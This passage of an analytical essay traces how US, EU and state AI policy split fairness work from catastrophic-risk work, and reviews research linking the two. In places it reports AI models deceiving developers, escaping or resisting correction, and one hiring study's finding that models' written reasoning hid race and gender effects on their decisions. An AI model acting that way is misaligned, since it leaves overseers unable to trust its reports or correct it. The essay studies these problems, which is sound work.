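On returning to office in January 2025, Trump cancelled Biden's executive order on AI and signed another calling for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's standards agency, housed the US AI Safety Institute and ran a consortium of companies and universities working with the institute. In early March, Biometric Update reported, NIST sent the consortium's members a revised agreement. In a copy obtained by the Associated Press, references to "AI safety", "AI fairness" and "responsible AI" had been removed, and researchers were now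 to work on "reducing ideological bias". *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) reports that the earlier agreement had encouraged them to look for discrimination in what models produce.

In February, Fortune (2025) had reported on planned job cuts that threatened to gut the institute itself. It survived under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in May 2026 NIST also removed "Safety" from the consortium's name. One of the consortium's six new task groups has "Bias" in its title, but it is meant to help intelligence analysts rely on language models and covers misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and attacks. Another group resumes earlier work on chemical and biological security. As in Britain, the part of the safety agenda closest to national defence did best.

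The hostility to fairness work had origins outside the debate over extinction. In early 2024 Google tried to stop its Gemini image generator from favouring white men and overcorrected, so that a request for America's founding fathers produced men who appeared to be Black, Asian and Native American. Google apologised and withdrew the feature, but conservatives made the episode a symbol of "woke AI". A year later Vice President JD Vance was still mocking it at the Paris summit, and the House Judiciary Committee sent subpoenas to 15 technology companies about past efforts to curb biased outputs.

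In July 2025 Trump barred federal agencies from buying chatbots that display partisan bias. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the order's definition of such bias includes DEI and critical race theory, which it describes as "an existential threat to reliable AI". The phrase does not refer to human extinction, and concern about extinction explains almost none of what happened to fairness policy in Washington.

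Alondra Nelson, a former science adviser to Biden, told the Associated Press that anyone who complains of ideological bias in AI has already accepted that AI systems can be biased. She did not expect the two camps to work together on it.

### Europe makes discrimination optional

The European Union comes closest to what the critics describe, because there discrimination lost its place and loss of control kept it.

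The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that make the most capable general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. These companies must assess and reduce "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of such models, can spread at scale, and has a significant effect on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because this definition is too abstract to work from, independent experts drafted a code of practice that companies can sign to show that they comply.

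The first draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, of November 2024, included large-scale discrimination on its main list of systemic risks, alongside loss of control and cyberattacks. The third draft, of March 2025, moved it to a second list of risks that companies might consider. Under the final text of July 2025, companies that sign must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess those they identify. Discrimination can be covered by this second requirement, but the company initially decides whether its model poses a discrimination risk large enough to count as systemic.

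The legal definition offers a reasonable argument for the move. A systemic risk has to be specific to very capable models, and a cheap résumé filter can discriminate just as an expensive chatbot can. The Act also has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring and lending, where most of the harm to applicants would occur. However, the Act's preamble lists harmful bias and discrimination as an example of systemic risk, and prejudice in a model that thousands of employers use spreads at scale.

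Industry pressure and the wording of the Act seem likelier causes of the change than fear of extinction. Companies had an interest in a shorter list, because every compulsory risk means more testing and paperwork. People who feared extinction did help draft the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who signed both of the 2023 warnings and chaired one of the drafting groups. But he was also involved in the first draft, which had discrimination on the main list, so his views alone can't explain its later removal. Still, when the experts decided which risks would be compulsory, they kept loss of control and dropped discrimination. Of the three cases, this one supports the distraction argument most.

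### Two state laws

Two US states show a similar contrast. California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that removes the duty to prevent such discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. Companies must still tell people when an automated tool materially influences an important decision about them, and face penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

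The new Colorado law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but the US Chamber of Commerce wants at least a year's grace after the state publishes its final rules (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*).

People in Colorado gave economic reasons for the change, although the two outcomes alone might suggest that catastrophe had taken priority over discrimination. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, legislators acted after critics said the original duties would stifle innovation. Elon Musk's company xAI has also gone to court, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that its challenge could delay the replacement. Musk has warned about extinction for more than a decade, but his company's lawsuit fits Gebru's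 complaint that AI firms resist liability much better than it fits the idea that concern about superintelligence distracted lawmakers from bias.

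## Proposals to treat bias and loss of control as one problem

Several researchers think the same work could reduce both bias and loss of control, which would make the fight over attention and money matter less. They point to causes the two problems share, ways one might lead to the other, or research questions both communities already study.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, argue that the two camps are largely stereotypes, which the press and social media exaggerate. People in both want tougher regulation, doubt that technology companies take ethics seriously, and worry that design flaws built in today will be hard to remove later. But the paper also identifies a root disagreement, which goodwill cannot remove, about how likely an AI system is to escape human control. A joint programme therefore has to make sense both to someone who thinks that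 will never happen and to someone who expects it within ten years.

### Shared causes

In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a 2023 essay for TIME, Brauner and Chan blame AI's present and future harms on the same failings. Both were doctoral students working on AI safety who had helped draft the one-sentence extinction statement that May and collect signatures for it. They argue that developers do not know how to build systems that reliably do what they intend, and that competition and weak accountability reward organisations for using those systems before anyone has tested them properly.

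Their best example of the first failing is software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, worked out what had gone wrong.

The goal was to find the patients with the greatest medical need. Need is hard to measure, so the developer used the cost of a patient's care as a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system predicts or maximises in place of what its designers want. Sick people usually cost more, but Black patients had less access to care, so health systems had spent less on them than on equally sick white patients. If two people have equally severe diabetes, but one sees a specialist every month and the other can't get an appointment, software that has learned from past bills will rank the first well above the second. Its forecast of their bills may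 still be perfectly accurate.

As a result, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same risk score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. They studied one algorithm at one medical centre, but the product was widely used and affected millions of people.

Safety researchers will recognise this fault from the imaginary paperclip machine, which also pursues exactly the target it was given, even though that target is wrong. Brauner and Chan expect AI systems to take over more of the economy, government and armed forces. If developers can't specify "medical need" correctly, they are unlikely to correctly specify what people want from a system with that much power.

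The comparison covers only half of the case for worry, though. The hospital software had the wrong target, but it did not resist being corrected. Obermeyer's team found the fault and built a new version, which *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes as both fairer and more accurate. Better proxies would make a bad goal less likely, but they wouldn't help anyone fix a system that resists correction, which is what safety researchers fear most.

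The argument about accountability is easier to extend to both dangers. The Dutch tax authority replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency, then wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud and drove them into poverty. Nobody stopped it in time, and competition can't explain this because a tax office has no commercial rivals. Brauner and Chan propose that independent auditors inspect AI companies, that people oversee critical decisions, and that more money go to safety and to research on social effects. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is a fantasy could support all of these proposals. Brauner and Chan also want governments to monitor who is using large amounts of computing power, but that would do little about résumé filters, which can run on very little.

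### Present harms that add up to a catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a bolder connection between smaller AI harms and existential risk. It describes accumulative existential risk, in which many such harms could weaken society over years, until a shock that it would once have survived causes a collapse it can't recover from. Most writing about extinction instead describes a decisive event, in which a superintelligent machine takes over. Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, which results from many individually trivial emissions.

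The paper illustrates the idea with a story set in 2040. Fake media have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents, markets crash, and riots spread. People no longer believe anything their governments say, which makes order harder to restore, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

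One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19 as a local crisis that soon disrupted economies everywhere. But the connected world also recovered from the pandemic, which weakens the example. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh proposes that separate bodies monitor each sector and pool their data, much as financial regulators watch for risks building up across banks. This monitoring would accompany continued, tighter central control of the most advanced systems.

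Discrimination plays a small part in Kasirzadeh's argument. In the story, AI systems single people out unfairly and deepen existing inequality, but the power grids would still fail and the markets would still crash without this. Kasirzadeh grants in a footnote that not every social harm has existential implications. The argument therefore links extinction much more firmly to cyberattacks, disinformation and mass unemployment than to bias.

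Kasirzadeh's argument also makes the importance of discrimination depend on whether it might help to bring down civilisation. Biased hiring would then deserve less attention if someone showed that it won't. Buolamwini and Gebru objected to the wrongful arrest of an innocent person without relying on that argument. Still, regulators who find Kasirzadeh persuasive would have a reason to reconsider the EU's decision to make discrimination an optional risk.

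### Shared research problems

A more modest proposal is to set aside the philosophical questions and look for problems that both communities want to solve. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) collected 3,555 papers, about half from each field. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, and most of the safety papers came from laboratories and institutes. They used an AI model to classify how each paper dealt with the other field, and a person checked 272 of the classifications.

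| How the paper treats the other field | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Disengagement: does not engage with it | 3,392 |
| Coexistence: acknowledges it but keeps the two agendas separate | 72 |
| Critical bridging: states the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 |
| Radical confrontation: mainly tries to discredit it | 32 |

Disengaged papers make up 95.4 percent of the total, but this is less bad than it sounds, because a paper could count as disengaged simply by never discussing the other field. A researcher testing whether a robot copes with noisy data has little reason to discuss it. It is perhaps more surprising that only 32 papers were hostile, so most of the bitterness seems to be in open letters, interviews and social media, which the study did not cover.

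AI ethics and AI safety research cover many of the same topics, even where the authors ignore each other. Researchers in both fields worry that benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) don't measure what they claim to, that systems fail when conditions change, and that governments lack the means to supervise companies. Both groups also want to explain why a model gave a particular answer, but for different purposes. An ethics researcher may want an explanation that a rejected borrower can act on, while a safety researcher may want one that reveals whether the model is deceiving its developers.

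Safety papers have also grown more similar to ethics papers over the years. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured this by using software to convert each title and abstract into numbers representing its meaning, then comparing the numbers. They caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose sound alike. They also found that papers engaging with the other field mentioned discrimination as a risk more often than disengaged papers did (42 to 50 percent, against 35), but proposed ways to make systems fairer less often (18 to 25 percent, against 30). These differences were not statistically significant after correction, so they are only a hint that people who write about uniting the fields are better at naming bias than at reducing it.

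A study of research collaboration appears to show a much deeper divide. *Mind the Gap!* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) analysed 6,442 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and reported that 83.1 percent of collaborations were within either AI ethics or AI safety.

That figure does not show a large middle group. Roytburg and Miller used the keywords in authors' papers to class them as "pure safety" (only safety terms), "pure ethics" (only ethics terms) or "mixed" (everyone else). Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51 percent were mixed. Yet the 83.1 percent seems to come from a count with no mixed category. The paper also reports that 73.5 percent of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' were with other ethics authors. If there are only two groups, those percentages imply that for every 100 links between safety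 authors, there were about 77 between ethics authors and 36 between the groups. On that count, 177 of 213 links, or 83.1 percent, were within a group. Roytburg and Miller must have either left out the mixed authors' links or assigned each of those authors to one of the two groups.

The 51 percent figure, by contrast, overstates the mixing, since a safety researcher who used one ethics term in one paper would count as mixed. A better measure of the divide is how easily chains of co-authors connect the two camps, and by that measure the divide is real but moderate. Chains of five steps or fewer connected 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent when the labels were shuffled at random.

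Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, because the best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest chains between the two fields. When the authors' field labels were shuffled, the figure was still 86.4 percent, so nearly all of that concentration comes from how scientists collaborate in general.

### A test on hiring

Among other remedies, Roytburg and Miller recommend looking for bias with interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between question and answer. Safety researchers developed many of these methods hoping to catch deceptive models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, had already tried them on bias in hiring. Marks works at Anthropic, and Karvonen had a grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has spent heavily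 on preventing AI catastrophes, so at least in this case money from the safety side paid for research on discrimination.

Karvonen and Marks first tried the usual remedy of instructing the model not to discriminate. It worked when the test included little more than a résumé. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page. With these details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Gao and colleagues found that most recent models favour the same groups. Karvonen and Marks's result also offers one reason why hiring audits disagree, since a model that looks fair in a simple test can fail a more realistic one.

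They then edited the models' internal representations, in which each piece of text is a long list of numbers. Karvonen and Marks fed in short descriptions of people and averaged the numbers separately for those that signalled a Black person and those that signalled a white person. The difference between the two averages gave a direction along which the model encodes race. While the model read real résumés, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along that direction to remove the difference between the races. They repeated the procedure for gender.

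The gaps usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. The method even worked when the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college. But it lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model.

An employer who rents a chatbot can't do this, because it requires access to the model's internal workings. Karvonen and Marks could apply it only to four openly available models, all now old. They tested only two racial groups and two genders, and mostly left out detailed job descriptions.

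The study's most useful finding for safety researchers was a by-product, and it concerned the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers hope to catch dangerous plans by reading this reasoning. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which one model changed its decision when they changed only the candidate's race or gender. Neither appeared in the written reasoning, so reading it would not have revealed the bias.

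This is the best argument for joint research, and it doesn't require agreement about extinction. Discrimination is already happening and researchers can measure it, so they can use it to test their methods for overseeing AI models. But a method that works on bias may not work on loss of control. Karvonen and Marks knew what they were looking for and had plenty of labelled examples, while nobody has a comparable set showing a powerful model secretly planning to escape.

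### Where the two problems come apart

A system can do exactly what its owner wants and still discriminate. If a landlord wants to keep Black families out and the screening software does so, the software is aligned with the landlord. If the buyers of the hospital algorithm had wanted to find expensive patients rather than sick ones, it would have worked as intended, and Black patients would still have lost out. Bristow and colleagues add that "misalignment" can be a euphemism when someone has lost a job or been given a criminal record because of a biased decision.

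Supporters of a joint approach can reply that alignment should account for the intentions of everyone a system affects. Roytburg and Miller suggest borrowing participatory design from the ethics community, which would mean asking tenants as well as landlords what the software should do. This is a fair reply, but tenants and landlords will sometimes want opposite things. Engineers have no authority to choose between them, which is why countries have discrimination law. Better technical control can prevent accidental discrimination, but it would also help an owner who discriminates on purpose.

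A fair system can also be uncontrollable. A machine that escaped its developers' control and harmed everyone equally would pass any test for discrimination. Bristow and colleagues report that some safety researchers compare working only on present harms to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

Proponents reply that no single remedy has to solve both problems, and Brauner and Chan concede that the two kinds of work sometimes differ. The same auditor can still test a model for both bias and deception, and joint teams could notice when one safeguard undermines another. For example, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite research by Weidinger and colleagues, who noted that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. These arguments are sensible, but they are unlikely to persuade people to spend much time on hiring software if they expect an AI takeover within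 five years.

Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, has a more political objection. On 1 November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris said that AI safety should cover threats to individuals and vulnerable groups as well as threats to all humanity. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) called this smart politics but warned critics of the industry against doing the same. He drew on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa's history of the Truman administration. The administration set out to protect Black Americans from white mobs by promising a right to safety from "lawless violence". In Murakawa's account, that wording implied that lawful violence was acceptable. Reformers ended up modernising the police, and prisons grew. Chen fears that "safe AI" will likewise leave activists arguing over audits and reporting rules, unable to challenge the surveillance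 and the weakening of workers that make AI profitable.

Some of the joint proposals do address power. Brauner and Chan want democratic oversight of computing power and data, which private companies now control. In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's collection, 13 of the 38 safety papers that try to bridge the divide discuss public overseers with the knowledge and authority to enforce rules, compared with only one of the 21 such papers from the ethics side.

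Britain's experience suggests a different danger from the one Chen described. Putting bias and loss of control under one institute did not protect work on bias once the politics changed.

Audits can still do good. It took an audit to show why the hospital software was passing over sick Black patients. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer said he hoped manufacturers would run basic checks before a product reaches a patient. But the same case also supports Chen's argument, because a corrected algorithm directs extra help to more Black patients without changing the unequal access to care that made their bills lower.
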